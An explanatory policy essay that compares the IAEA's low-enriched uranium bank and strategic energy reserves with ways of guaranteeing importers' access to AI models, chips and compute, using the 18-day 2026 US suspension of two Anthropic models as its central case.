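# Nuclear Fuel Banks and Strategic Energy Reserves as Precedents for Guaranteed AI Access

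## Why states seek assured supply, and the 2026 suspension of two AI models

Supply assurance is any arrangement that promises a buyer continued access to a good if its normal supply fails. Governments have built such arrangements for reactor fuel, oil, natural gas and minerals. Some are physical stockpiles, while others are little more than a written promise from one state to another. They exist because hardly any country produces everything its economy needs, and because foreign supply can stop even when the buyer can pay, for example because of a war, an embargo or a change of law in the supplier's country.

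A country that fears a cutoff can also make the good itself. This is national duplication when home production costs more than buying abroad and the government pays the difference because it fears a cutoff. Suppliers dislike duplication because they lose a customer. With uranium, it is also dangerous, because the plants that enrich uranium for reactor fuel (by raising the share of the isotope uranium-235) can make weapons material too. Supplier states have therefore offered reserves and guarantees, partly so that importers would feel less need to build their own enrichment plants. The same problem arose in artificial intelligence (AI) in June 2026, when a US export-control order led to the worldwide suspension of two leading AI models.

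### When dearer home production pays

The arithmetic is that of insurance. Suppose a country imports a good for $1 billion a year and could make the same quantity at home for $1.3 billion, so that independence costs an extra $300 million every year. Suppose also that a cutoff would do $5 billion of damage before the country found another source. If the government puts the chance of a cutoff in any one year at 2%, its expected loss is 0.02 × $5 billion, or $100 million, and it should go on importing. If it puts the chance at 10%, the expected loss is $500 million and the dearer home plant is the better bargain. The break-even point is 6%. In general, duplication pays when

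extra yearly cost < yearly probability of a cutoff × loss from a cutoff.

A guarantee can reduce either factor on the right-hand side, the probability of a cutoff or the damage it would cause. A reserve that the country could draw on while it looked for a new supplier might cut the damage from $5 billion to $1 billion. At a 10% chance of cutoff, the expected loss then falls to $100 million, and importing is again the better choice. A supplier's promise can lower the buyer's estimate of the probability, but only as far as the buyer believes it. If the buyer fears a cutoff by the same government that makes the promise, its estimate may hardly change.

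The example is crude. A government facing a loss it could not survive will pay well above the expected loss to avoid it, as householders do when they buy fire insurance. On the other hand, the calculation assumes that a domestic plant removes the risk altogether, which is not true of a plant that depends on imported machinery.

Both complications are large in AI. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) studies "middle powers", rich countries such as Japan, South Korea and the members of the European Union (EU) that cannot match the United States or China. It puts the expected 2026 capital spending of five US companies (Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) at more than $700 billion, much of it for AI. The EU's July 2026 tender for up to seven "gigafactories", very large AI data centres, offers up to €10 billion of public money, and the EU hopes to attract at least €20 billion from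 private investors. Spending of this kind still does not buy full independence. Noetra, a Japanese consortium developing home-grown models for robotics, plans to run about 27,500 chips from the US company Nvidia, and so remains exposed to US jurisdiction.

Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, argues in *Import Imperatives* that a country that runs its whole economy on its own models and data centres, paying more in peacetime than anyone else, will be "broke by the time wartime comes around". Yet he does not think middle powers can go without the best systems. Firms with weaker AI may lose out to foreign rivals, and states with weaker AI may have to defend their networks against attackers with better systems. In the terms of the example, the extra cost of duplication is very high, and the loss from a cutoff is quite possibly very high too.

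### The goods a supplier can withhold

AI reaches an importing country in several forms, and a supplier can withdraw each at a different point.

AI chips are specialised processors that do the large amount of arithmetic AI requires. An exporter can refuse to sell more of them but cannot easily take back those already delivered. Compute is the processing power that chips provide once installed in a data centre with electricity, cooling and fast connections. A country can own compute or rent it from a cloud company, but it may lose access to rented compute when the rental ends.

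Developers first use compute to train a model, adjusting a vast set of numbers, called weights, until the model gives useful answers. According to a footnote in Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the weights and the architecture (the design that fixes how the numbers combine) make up the entire working model. Anyone who has the weights and enough chips can run the model without further help. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

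Other developers keep the weights private and sell live access. The customer sends a request over the internet, the model runs on computers belonging to its developer or a cloud company, and an answer comes back. Software can also send requests through an application programming interface, or API, which lets a business build the model into its own products. If the provider cuts off access, the customer keeps only the answers it has already received, so live access is the easiest of these goods to withdraw.

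Middle powers today import AI mostly through open-weight models, API calls and ordinary subscriptions, and Leicht considers none of these dependable. Open models are usually a generation behind the best closed ones, and their developers may stop releasing them. Young companies that are still experimenting with their prices and products set the terms of API and subscription access, and foreign customers have little means of enforcing those terms.

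### Gouged, pinched or cut off

An importer can be harmed without losing its supply entirely, and the remedies for different harms vary so much that choosing the wrong one wastes money. Leicht distinguishes three levels of risk.

In the mildest case, the exporter exploits its position by gradually raising prices or leaving the full-strength model out of next year's contract. Software vendors do the same, and the remedy is competition. A country should avoid data-centre deals that tie it to one developer's models, and should design its software so that it can replace one model with another. Building a national AI industry would be far too expensive a way to solve a pricing problem.

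The next risk is a squeeze on quantity, which Leicht compares to OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel. The comparison holds because every use of a model takes computing power that could do other work. An exporter short of capacity may prefer to serve customers at home or train its next model. It may also hold back supply to keep prices up, and it can blame a technical constraint that outsiders cannot check. A country can reduce this risk by using data centres in several places with different owners (Leicht mentions the Gulf and Norway as well as local sites) and by having some compute of its own, though that costs a good deal more.

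The most serious level is a complete cutoff, with Russia as the model. Leicht thinks a cutoff would wreck the exporting country's credibility and its companies' business for years, but he does not believe an importer can fully escape the danger. He recommends narrower protections: secure domestic infrastructure for national-security uses, and a second-rank developer among the importer's close allies to fall back on. For Europe, that might be the French company Mistral.

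The three levels affect the earlier calculation differently. Gouging mostly raises the price of imports, which narrows the cost gap that makes duplication unattractive. A cutoff may be unlikely, but the loss would be so large that it can still dominate the calculation. Leicht's scheme assumes that the exporter acts for gain or leverage, but neither was clearly the motive for the first big interruption of AI supply.

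### From the order of 12 June to the return of Fable

On 9 June 2026 the US developer Anthropic released one model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had safeguards that passed requests on certain topics to an older model. Claude Mythos 5 lacked some of those safeguards and went only to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

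Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on a Friday, the company received an export-control directive from the US government. It barred all foreign nationals from both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The stated concern was a way to bypass the model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued the same day, complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and disputed that the finding justified a recall, but the company complied. According to Reuters in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had written that the models might end up with military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern, and had threatened criminal and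 civil penalties.

Anthropic switched off both models for everyone, although the directive did not require it to cut off Americans. It did so because the directive took effect immediately and it had no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real time, an explanation the company repeated in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Its other models stayed available, so customers lost the best product but fell back on the next best, a much smaller loss than having no AI at all.

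The legal basis was new. The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which lets its export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, tell a single company in confidence that it now needs a licence. Until then, the bureau had consistently treated remote use of cloud software as not being an export when the underlying technology wasn't transferred. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, lists three advisory opinions that took this position, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, and points to a bill before Congress that would grant the power to control such use. One of the two provisions Lutnick cited concerns military-intelligence users in particular countries, but he applied it to every foreign person in the world, a step for which the firm knew of no precedent.

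Part of the legal argument concerns the "deemed export" rule, which treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner on US soil as exporting it to that person's home country. The rule applies only when technology is released, and Harvard Law Review doubts that a reply to a prompt counts as a release. The government will most likely respond by citing distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the replies. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the directive struck down. For an importer, the outcome of the suit matters less than the sequence of events. A foreign firm that had studied the rules on 11 June would have had good reason to think that live access needed no licence, but it would have lost that access the next day.

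Lutnick relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June he let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to organisations listed in an annex, including their foreign employees, but kept the restrictions on Fable 5. He also reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The list included more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

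The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days. In return, the technology site 9to5Mac reported, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with officials on procedures for future releases and report malicious activity. Fable 5 became available again worldwide on 1 July. As of 30 June, Anthropic had restored Mythos 5 only to a set of US organisations and was still working with the government to extend access to other domestic and foreign partners. The company announced on 1 July that access to both models was restored, but did not say whether this included the foreign partners.

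### A kill switch, or the only tool to hand

Many observers took the episode as proof that the US government can switch off other countries' access to AI. Brookings cites it as one reason the risk to middle powers "is not abstract", along with a licence requirement that Washington placed on Nvidia's H20 chips for China in 2025 and later reversed. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) warns American developers that, until Congress acts, the government can suspend their flagship products with little notice.

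In *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*, written for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a think tank, Nick Reiners (2026) finds the European alarm overblown. He describes the order as a kneejerk response to a reported security flaw by an administration whose only available tool was export controls. If the White House wanted to coerce its allies, he argues, it had means less damaging to its own most profitable companies. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) likewise reports that the United States had no standard process for testing such a claim and no proportionate remedy if it proved true. Rasser also records a third suspicion, that the order was retaliation in a domestic quarrel, though his own argument does not depend on it. The suspicion arises because the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk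 in March, after the company sought limits on the use of its models.

The evidence on motive favours Reiners. The reported conditions for lifting the controls bound Anthropic and required nothing of any foreign government, whereas a campaign of coercion would normally make demands of the governments it targeted. The order was aimed at foreigners, and American customers also lost service because Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign, so their loss of service is weaker support for Reiners's view than it looks.

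But a mistaken cutoff harms a buyer as much per day as a deliberate one, and the US government had shown that it would act within hours on a contested reading of its own law. That gave importers reason to think a future cutoff more likely. They could also see that the organisations on Lutnick's list of 26 June, the first to regain access, were American. Buying from a second US developer would have protected them only partly, because in the same weeks the government asked OpenAI to confine its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, as Sobhan reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026). Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which a single event disables several apparently separate suppliers at once.

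The right remedy depends partly on the motive for the June suspension. If the problem was a missing procedure, better procedure should make a repeat less likely. Rasser proposes a statutory review agency with graduated emergency powers and, eventually, mutual recognition among allies. If a government meant to use access as leverage, an importer would need something that government could not switch off. Reiners wants Washington to guarantee access, and notes that the EU has not yet obtained even an informal assurance.

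## Which AI goods can be held in reserve

An importer that doubts Washington's assurances can try to build its own reserve in case supply stops. An oil importer can fill tanks, but an AI importer first has to work out which parts of AI would last in storage and still be useful when needed.

Five properties determine how well a good suits a reserve. The holder can store it, and it keeps its value in storage. Its units are interchangeable, so the reserve can replace whatever the holder has lost. The holder can use it without the supplier, and the supplier cannot revoke it. Low-enriched uranium (LEU), the material of most reactor fuel, comes close to this ideal. Uranium-235 has a half-life of about 700 million years, so a sealed cylinder of LEU loses almost none of its energy in thirty years. AI goods are less suitable, and they differ in which properties they lack.

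| Good | Storable | Keeps its value | Interchangeable | Works without the supplier | Irrevocable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEU, for comparison | Yes | Yes, for decades | Largely | Yes, once a factory has made it into fuel | Physically, yes |
| Chips in a warehouse | Yes | No: about 70% lost in three years | Partly | Only with a data centre, power and software | Physically, yes |
| Installed compute | The machines, but not their output | No: it ages like boxed chips | Partly | Largely, if the holder owns it | If owned; not if rented |
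| Deposited copy of weights | Yes | Same ability, falling rank | Partly | With chips and the key | Depends on who has the key |
| Open-weight model | Yes | Same ability, falling rank | Partly | With chips | Yes, after download |
| Live access | No | Nothing to keep | Partly | No | No |
| Updates and technicians | Updates no; staff can stay on the payroll | Skills date | Partly | Only with home-trained staff | Not if the supplier sends them |

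### Six goods against the five tests

A buyer can store chips in a warehouse, but running them takes power and cooling, which can run short even when chips do not. In 2024 and 2025, power for data centres was the usual constraint on AI expansion, according to *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). A country that had stockpiled chips in those years might have been unable to run them. Chips are also not straightforward substitutes for one another. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, warns that a chip's real performance can differ greatly from its specifications, depending on software, memory and the connections between chips.

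Installed compute does not face that obstacle. A holder that owns the chips can run any model whose weights it has, possibly within hours. But time when a chip stands idle cannot be saved for later use.

A developer could also deposit a copy of a model's weights with the importer or a neutral custodian. Storage would cost very little. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot announced in July 2026, was then by far the largest open-weight model, with 2.8 trillion weights, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). At one byte per weight, that is 2.8 terabytes, which fits on a single hard drive. Running the model takes far more equipment. Nvidia's H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the holder would need 35 of them just to load one copy, and many more to serve a large number of users. Developers keep the weights of their closed models secret,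 so a deposited copy would need to be encrypted, and whoever holds the decryption key would control the reserve. If the developer or its government holds the key, the importer still depends on a promise to release it.

An open-weight model has no lock. Live access fails nearly every test, as Fable 5's customers found in June.

All of these goods also depend on people and ongoing repairs. A country can't stockpile security patches that haven't been written yet. It can train its own engineers and keep paying them through the years when the reserve isn't needed, but this is expensive. If it relies on engineers on loan from the supplier, their government can recall them.

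### What three years do to an idle chip

An idle chip does the same arithmetic after three years as on the day of purchase. Its replacement value falls because the same money buys more performance each year. If performance per dollar grows at a yearly rate g, then

replacement value after t years = purchase price ÷ (1 + g)^t.

Epoch AI estimated g by dividing the combined performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025 by the inflation-adjusted amount spent on them. It found growth of about 49% a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. At that rate, chips that cost $100 million would have a replacement value after three years of $100 million ÷ 1.49³, or about $30 million. Epoch's interval gives a range of $22 million to $40 million. To keep the reserve's replacement value at $100 million, the owner would have to buy about $33 million of new chips every year,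 in addition to paying for the building and security.

Yearly growth varied widely around this average, so how much value a reserve loses depends on when it was bought. Price-performance grew by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. On Epoch AI's yearly averages, a reserve bought in 2023 would have lost 19% of its replacement value by 2024 and 57% by 2025. These figures measure chips by their rated arithmetic speed, which may understate how fast they become outdated for some work. An entry from November 2026 in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the yearly growth of capacity for "agentic inference" (running models that carry out long tasks on their own) at 4.6-fold, compared with 2.6-fold for computing capacity.

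The formula fails in a shortage because it assumes that the new chips are for sale. CNAS reports that in 2026 the H100, a chip from 2023, rented for more than it had several years earlier. A stockpile from 2023 would thus have held its market value much better than the calculation suggests, though its owner would have given up three years of rent. It would also have been worth most when other supplies ran short, as a reserve should be.

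The forgone rent represents computing work that the stored chips could have done. Taiwan's TSMC makes roughly 90% of the world's most advanced chips and needs two to four years, sometimes longer, to build a new plant. CNAS expected the market to stay tight until at least the end of 2026, and in November Epoch AI still described demand as outstripping supply. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that demand for tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, also appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Anthropic had already tightened usage limits at peak hours. CNAS counts every chip sold to China as one fewer for American companies and their allies, and by the same reasoning a stored chip is one fewer for everybody. A government that stockpiled enough chips to matter would worsen the shortage it was trying to insure against.

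### A year-old copy of the best model

Model weights do not wear out. A copy that drafts letters or checks code this year will do it just as well in ten years if there are chips that can run it, but it will rank lower against newer models.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks (standard tests of AI ability) into one score per model. Epoch AI found that the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A copy of the best model from a year ago therefore trails today's best model by about 14 points. For comparison, about 8 points separate OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, from its GPT-5.5, released in April 2026.

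The present gap may be wider. The best model of December 2025, GPT-5.2 Pro, scored 155, and Globaia, a website that charts Epoch's data, puts the frontier in late 2026 at 174. These scores are not directly comparable, because Epoch changed its method on 4 November 2026, and the original GPT-4 scores 126 in the older figures and 122 in Globaia's. The more cautious estimate is 14 points a year. At that rate, a custodian that wanted to stay within 7 points of the frontier would need a new deposit every six months.

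Stored chips lose value much more slowly than the price of AI performance falls, because an old chip can run a new and more efficient model, provided its owner can still get one. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls five- to tenfold a year, and Epoch AI's September 2026 estimate is about 13-fold. Better hardware explains part of that fall, but better software explains much of it, so applying the 13-fold rate to the warehouse would wrongly value $100 million of chips at about $45,000 after three years.

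Software gains make deposited weights relatively more expensive to run, because the frozen copy receives none of them. Dividing 13 by the 1.49 that hardware contributes leaves a factor of about nine, so a year-old copy might cost up to nine times as much to run, on the same chips, as the cheapest current model with the same score. This estimate is rough, since prices also move with competition and profit margins, but it suggests that falling back on old weights in an emergency would take far more compute than users' current consumption implies.

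### Open-weight models as a fallback

Anyone can already build a reserve of model weights by downloading open ones, which is free, requires no treaty, and is nearly as good as a negotiated deposit of the best model. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models trailed the closed frontier from January to May 2026 by an average of four months and 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. A deposit renewed once a year would trail by 0 to 14 points, averaging 7.

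Other measurements are less favorable to open models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts the lag at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, perhaps because developers can tune their models to questions they have seen. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that a UK government institute found a lag of four to seven months in cyber capabilities, where the difference would matter most to a state under attack. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an October 2026 estimate of six to seven months.

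When Fable 5 was suspended in June, customers could still use Claude Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model that the order did not cover, or Kimi K2.6, one of the strongest open-weight models at the time. Fable 5 scored 162.5 in Epoch AI's table, Opus 4.8 scored 157.7, and Kimi K2.6 scored 151. Switching to Kimi K2.6 therefore meant a drop of 11.5 points, more than twice the 4.8-point drop from switching to Opus 4.8, though a wider order could have removed Opus 4.8 too. The scores could be off by a few points either way, so the ratio is approximate.

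If developers stop publishing weights, copies already downloaded will keep working but fall another 14 points behind the newest models each year. For new open models, an importer depends heavily on Chinese companies such as Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai, which made many of the strongest ones in Epoch's figures.

Permanence also worries supplier governments. Users can strip the safeguards from an open model, as Semafor notes, and nobody can recall it once it is released. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes, published but not yet shipped to users, into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. Defenders can use the same skill to find vulnerabilities first, but a supplier state that reads such results will hesitate to hand over a stronger model it cannot take back.

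### Stock and capacity

An oil reserve is a reserve stock, which runs down as the holder draws on it. Ninety million barrels cover a shortfall of 1 million barrels a day for 90 days, or of 3 million for 30. Reserve capacity is equipment that its owner keeps ready, or has promised to hand over, to produce a service when someone needs it. Ten thousand installed chips can replace the lost output of ten thousand similar chips for a day or for two years, but they cannot fully cover a larger shortfall, even for an hour.

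An AI reserve has to be mostly computing capacity. Model weights are like a stockpile that is never used up, but they produce nothing without chips to run them. Chips kept in storage can provide capacity only after months of construction, unless a building with power is already available.

Capacity has a great advantage over a stock because it need not lie idle. The owner can use it for ordinary work, provided the reserve's managers can call on it in an emergency. This removes most of the opportunity cost, but the difficulty is then deciding whose work has to stop in an emergency.

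### The computing reserve of 2021

The US National Science and Technology Council, the White House body that coordinates federal science policy, set out a plan of this kind in its blueprint *National Strategic Computing Reserve* (2021). The plan grew out of the COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium, which agencies, universities and companies formed in March 2020 to give researchers studying the virus access to supercomputers. The consortium grew to 43 members, reviewed more than 180 proposals and supported over 100 projects.

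The consortium improvised, and the council lists the problems this caused. Other research had to wait while the machines ran pandemic work, and the staff were overloaded. Because the members had signed no formal partnership agreements, the consortium could support only open, publishable research, which excluded much of the work on treatments and patient care. The council also concluded that, besides machines, users needed experts, software and data organised in advance.

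The council's models for a permanent version were the Civil Reserve Air Fleet and the Merchant Marine, civilian aircraft and ships that assist the US military in a crisis. A federally funded computing centre might receive money for extra capacity when it installs a new system. It would use that capacity for its own work in normal times and, in return, commit a much larger fraction of the whole system during an emergency. For example, if a centre that needs 100 machines received money for 20 more and pledged half of the 120, the government would pay for 20 machines and be able to call on 60.

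The council put the cost of the extra capacity at 20% of an agency's yearly investment in computing, so an agency that spends $500 million would pay another $100 million. A programme office and a shared software platform would each cost $2 million a year. The office would draft the conditions for activation, a separate federal body would approve them, and the members would hold an exercise at least once a year. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which answered the government's call for comments, wanted to deny providers any right to opt out once their machines matched a need. It also warned that the emergency might disable the reserve's own machines.

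The scheme did not get much further than planning. NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research, describes a pilot office whose members include the Defense Department, the Energy Department's Office of Science and the National Institutes of Health. It lists a tabletop exercise, with a report dated December 2024, and a workshop in March 2025. It now names the Strategic National Stockpile, the government's store of medical supplies, as its model, which is an odd choice for a plan that relies on capacity that can be called on when needed.

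Even in full operation, the reserve would have addressed a different danger from the one importers face. The council planned for surges in domestic demand, when an epidemic or a hurricane requires urgent calculations, and it assumed that suppliers would be willing to help. A foreign government that had lost access to American models would gain nothing from the reserve. The contractual idea is more useful to importers, since a state could subsidise domestic data centres in exchange for the right to use them when needed, and could keep suitable model weights ready to load.

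### OpenAI's request for strategic compute

Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, asked the leaders of both parties in Congress for a reserve of "strategic compute" in a letter on 26 May, 17 days before the order that suspended Fable 5. The reserve would be a dedicated supply of chips, data centres, energy and technical operators on which the US government could run the most advanced models. Lehane cited the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, the government's emergency store of crude oil, as a precedent, but conceded that the two differ.

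The main argument for building early is that new models arrive every few months and new data centres take much longer, so an agency that waits for a model before ordering the machines will always be late. Lehane's example is Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. Because Venado was already running, researchers there could use OpenAI's o3 model on national security problems when the model became available. The example supports building early but offers little evidence about a reserve, since Venado was already in use and no supply had failed.

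The petroleum comparison is weak in other ways too. Lehane wants the compute to be "refreshable", which is necessary given how quickly chips depreciate, but crude stored in a cavern doesn't need regular replacement. The letter doesn't specify a quantity, a cost or conditions for release. A refiner can also process crude from the reserve without the original seller's permission, whereas the government's chips could run a closed frontier model only while its developer continued to supply it.

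OpenAI has a commercial interest in the proposal. It sells the models that would run on such machines, and a standing federal budget for compute would enlarge its market. The letter also promotes two OpenAI programmes, Daybreak and Trusted Access for Cyber, as part of the answer. The shortage Lehane describes may still be real, since CNAS, which does not sell models, also found chips scarce that month. The proposal's beneficiary is the US government. The letter describes allies as countries to support but gives them no claim on the capacity.

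### How far Leicht's objection goes

"You can't stockpile AI capability", Leicht writes in *Import Imperatives*, so an importer is always exposed to sudden changes in supply. *Datacenter Delusions*, also by Leicht, explains that a country can fill an oil reserve or a gas store before winter but cannot store tokens, so a disruption takes effect immediately and leaves little room for a policy response.

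He is right about tokens, with a small exception, because nobody can store answers to questions that have not yet come up. The exception is that the software a model has written and the security fixes it has helped to make remain after the model is gone.

The claim is too strong if it covers the means of producing tokens. A country with its own chips, a copy of the weights and trained staff can keep producing them after a cutoff, and how well it manages depends mostly on how long the cutoff lasts. The June controls lasted 18 days. At 14 points a year, the frontier moves about 0.7 points in that time, so a copy deposited the day before the controls began would barely have fallen behind. Over three years, if the trend held, the same copy would fall 42 points behind, more than the gap between the GPT-4 of March 2023 and Fable 5.

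Leicht's stronger argument is that, in the long run, even a country that runs all its AI at home must keep importing new chips and models, so it gains little independence at a high price. Domestic data centres in many rich countries face more expensive energy and higher overheads, and governments may have to subsidise the output or oblige firms to buy it. This argument is stronger against moving a whole economy onto domestic machines than against keeping a smaller reserve for hospitals, power grids and network defence. Leicht himself sees a case for running some vital systems at home.

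Leicht's own remedy, a fallback developer such as Mistral, is also a form of reserve capacity. He suggests that serving as a shared fallback for European allies might help keep the company viable. Like an airline in the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, it would earn its revenue from ordinary customers and be available when the allies needed it. Unlike with stored weights, the allies would be paying for a team that can keep improving its models.

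## The IAEA's bank of low-enriched uranium

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear programmes, has owned a reserve of low-enriched uranium (LEU) since 2019. The IAEA LEU Bank holds 90 tonnes at a factory in eastern Kazakhstan. Uranium keeps in storage far better than any AI good. The bank is a mechanism of last resort, open only to buyers who have failed to obtain uranium from the market or another state. The agency publishes the conditions for a release, and its head decides whether a request meets them.

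### From ore to fuel assembly

Reactor fuel is made in several steps, often in several countries. A mine supplies natural uranium, less than 1% of which is uranium-235. A conversion plant turns it into uranium hexafluoride, a compound that becomes a gas when heated. An enrichment plant then raises the share of uranium-235, usually to 3–5%, producing low-enriched uranium (LEU). Finally, a fuel factory converts the hexafluoride into an oxide powder, presses it into pellets, seals them in metal rods and bundles the rods into assemblies that fit one type of reactor.

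The bank's LEU has been through every production step except being made into fuel assemblies, so the common name "fuel bank" is a little misleading, as Harvey explains in *From Theory to Reality*. A country that has lost its enrichment supplier can use the LEU, but one whose fuel factory has stopped deliveries gains nothing from it unless another factory can make assemblies for its reactors.

Some people wanted the bank to cover fabrication too. *The IAEA LEU Bank* (2017), a history by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), the private American organisation that proposed the bank, gives the reasons against this. Reactors use so many fuel designs that a store of finished assemblies would cost far more than a store of LEU, and each assembly would suit few customers, while most operating reactors can use fuel made from LEU. Fabrication also carries little weapons risk compared with enrichment.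 These are good reasons for a non-proliferation body to start with LEU, but they leave importers without a guarantee of fabrication, the last step in making fuel. In 2006 Japan had proposed that states report their spare capacity at every step, including fabrication, and that the IAEA use standby agreements to match it to countries with supply problems. According to Harvey, this was still only a proposal in 2011.

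### Thirteen years from pledge to full stock

Mohamed ElBaradei, then the IAEA's Director General, called in 2003 for a new system that would assure states of a supply of reactor fuel while limiting the spread of enrichment. A chapter by Zoryana Vovchok in Yudin's *Multilateralization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2011) describes the three layers he had in mind by 2007: the existing market, then commitments by suppliers, and a reserve to back up both.

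In September 2006 Sam Nunn, a former US senator and co-chairman of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), offered the IAEA $50 million from the American investor Warren Buffett on two conditions. Member states had to add $100 million in cash or LEU, and the agency had to approve the reserve, both within two years. Nunn had suggested that governments match the gift one to one, but Buffett insisted on two to one. The United States gave $49.54 million, the United Arab Emirates and Kuwait $10 million each, and Norway $5 million. The European Union pledged about €25 million. Kuwait's pledge met the target in March 2009, but the agency's 35-state Board of Governors had still not approved the plan, and NTI extended its deadline three times.

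Many developing countries suspected that a fuel guarantee would become a reason to deny them enrichment. Some early proposals had required states to make a binding promise not to build enrichment plants. The plan that reached the Board required no such promise and stated that access to the bank would not affect a state's right to its own fuel cycle. On 3 December 2010 the Board approved it by 28 votes to none, with six abstentions and Pakistan absent. A year earlier, eight members had voted against a similar Russian reserve. Horner, in *IAEA Board Approves Fuel Bank Plan*, attributes the change partly to American lobbying and partly to new members on the Board, so the vote does not prove that the critics had changed their minds.

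Kazakhstan was the only country that offered to host the bank. It had given up the nuclear weapons it inherited from the Soviet Union, and its Ulba Metallurgical Plant had decades of experience with uranium. According to Vovchok, the IAEA's staff wanted a site like Ulba because its workers could empty a damaged cylinder and refill another. Negotiations still took nearly three and a half years. Rauf (2015), who coordinated the agency's work on fuel assurances until 2012, blames inexperience on both sides and the agency's own demands.

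The IAEA and Kazakhstan signed the agreement in August 2015, and it took effect on 31 January 2017. The IAEA owns and controls the LEU and pays one euro a year for the building. Kazakhstan pays for storage, including electricity, heating and staff, according to World Nuclear News' *Kazakhstan signs IAEA 'fuel bank' agreement*. Plant staff may enter the building without the IAEA's permission only in an emergency. The agreement lasts ten years and renews automatically unless either party ends it. If the ten years began when the agreement took effect, the first renewal is due at the end of January 2027.

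Kazakhstan is landlocked, so the bank also needed transit rights through neighbouring countries. Russia agreed in June 2015 to let the agency's LEU cross its territory without interference or tax, and China signed a transit agreement in April 2017. The French company Orano delivered 32 cylinders in October 2019, after more than four weeks in transit by truck, ship and the Russian and Kazakh railways. Kazatomprom, Kazakhstan's state uranium company, delivered the other 28 on 10 December. Its uranium came from Kazakhstan but was enriched in Russia. All 60 cylinders therefore passed through Russia, which is awkward for a reserve meant to work when a major supplier won't cooperate, though the agreement with China gives the bank a second route out.

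The full stock arrived 13 years after Nunn's offer and five years after the original target date. Donors had contributed about $150 million, which the IAEA (2019) expected to cover at least 20 years of operation. That averages about $7.5 million a year over 20 years, but most of the money probably went into uranium that the agency still owns, since Rauf had expected the LEU, cylinders and protective packaging to cost at least $130 million. He also complained that the agency's staff had cited confidentiality to withhold detailed financial and purchasing plans from the Board, and that the donors had failed to insist on disclosure.

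### Who may draw on the bank

A member state can buy LEU from the bank only if it meets five criteria, which the IAEA defines as follows:

1. Exceptional circumstances affecting availability, transfer or both have disrupted the supply of LEU to a nuclear power plant.
2. The state is unable to secure LEU from the commercial market, through state-to-state arrangements or by any other such means.
3. The IAEA has concluded, in its most recent Safeguards Implementation Report for the state, that there has been no diversion of declared nuclear material.
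4. The Board of Governors has no issues relating to safeguards implementation in the state under consideration.
5. The state has a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA, under which safeguards will apply to the LEU it receives.

Safeguards are the inspections and accounting the IAEA uses to check that civil nuclear material has not gone into weapons. A comprehensive safeguards agreement applies them to all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities.

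The Director General decides whether a request qualifies and keeps the Board informed, so the applicant does not have to win a vote during a crisis. Harvey attributes the assurance's value to this combination of known rules and a neutral judge. States can still influence the result, because an open safeguards question before the Board blocks a release. Harvey expects the Board to protect applicants, since a majority can reject a false accusation, but a hostile majority could also leave the accusation unresolved.

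It may be harder to establish why a supply failed. A 2009 draft excluded disruptions with technical or commercial causes. Goldschmidt (2009), a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, objected in *Assurance of Nuclear Fuel Supply* that the agency does not know the terms of fuel contracts and is not competent to rule on who broke them. Contracts normally leave that question to three arbitrators, who can take months or years. Goldschmidt also doubted that the Director General could confirm that an applicant had tried every other seller.

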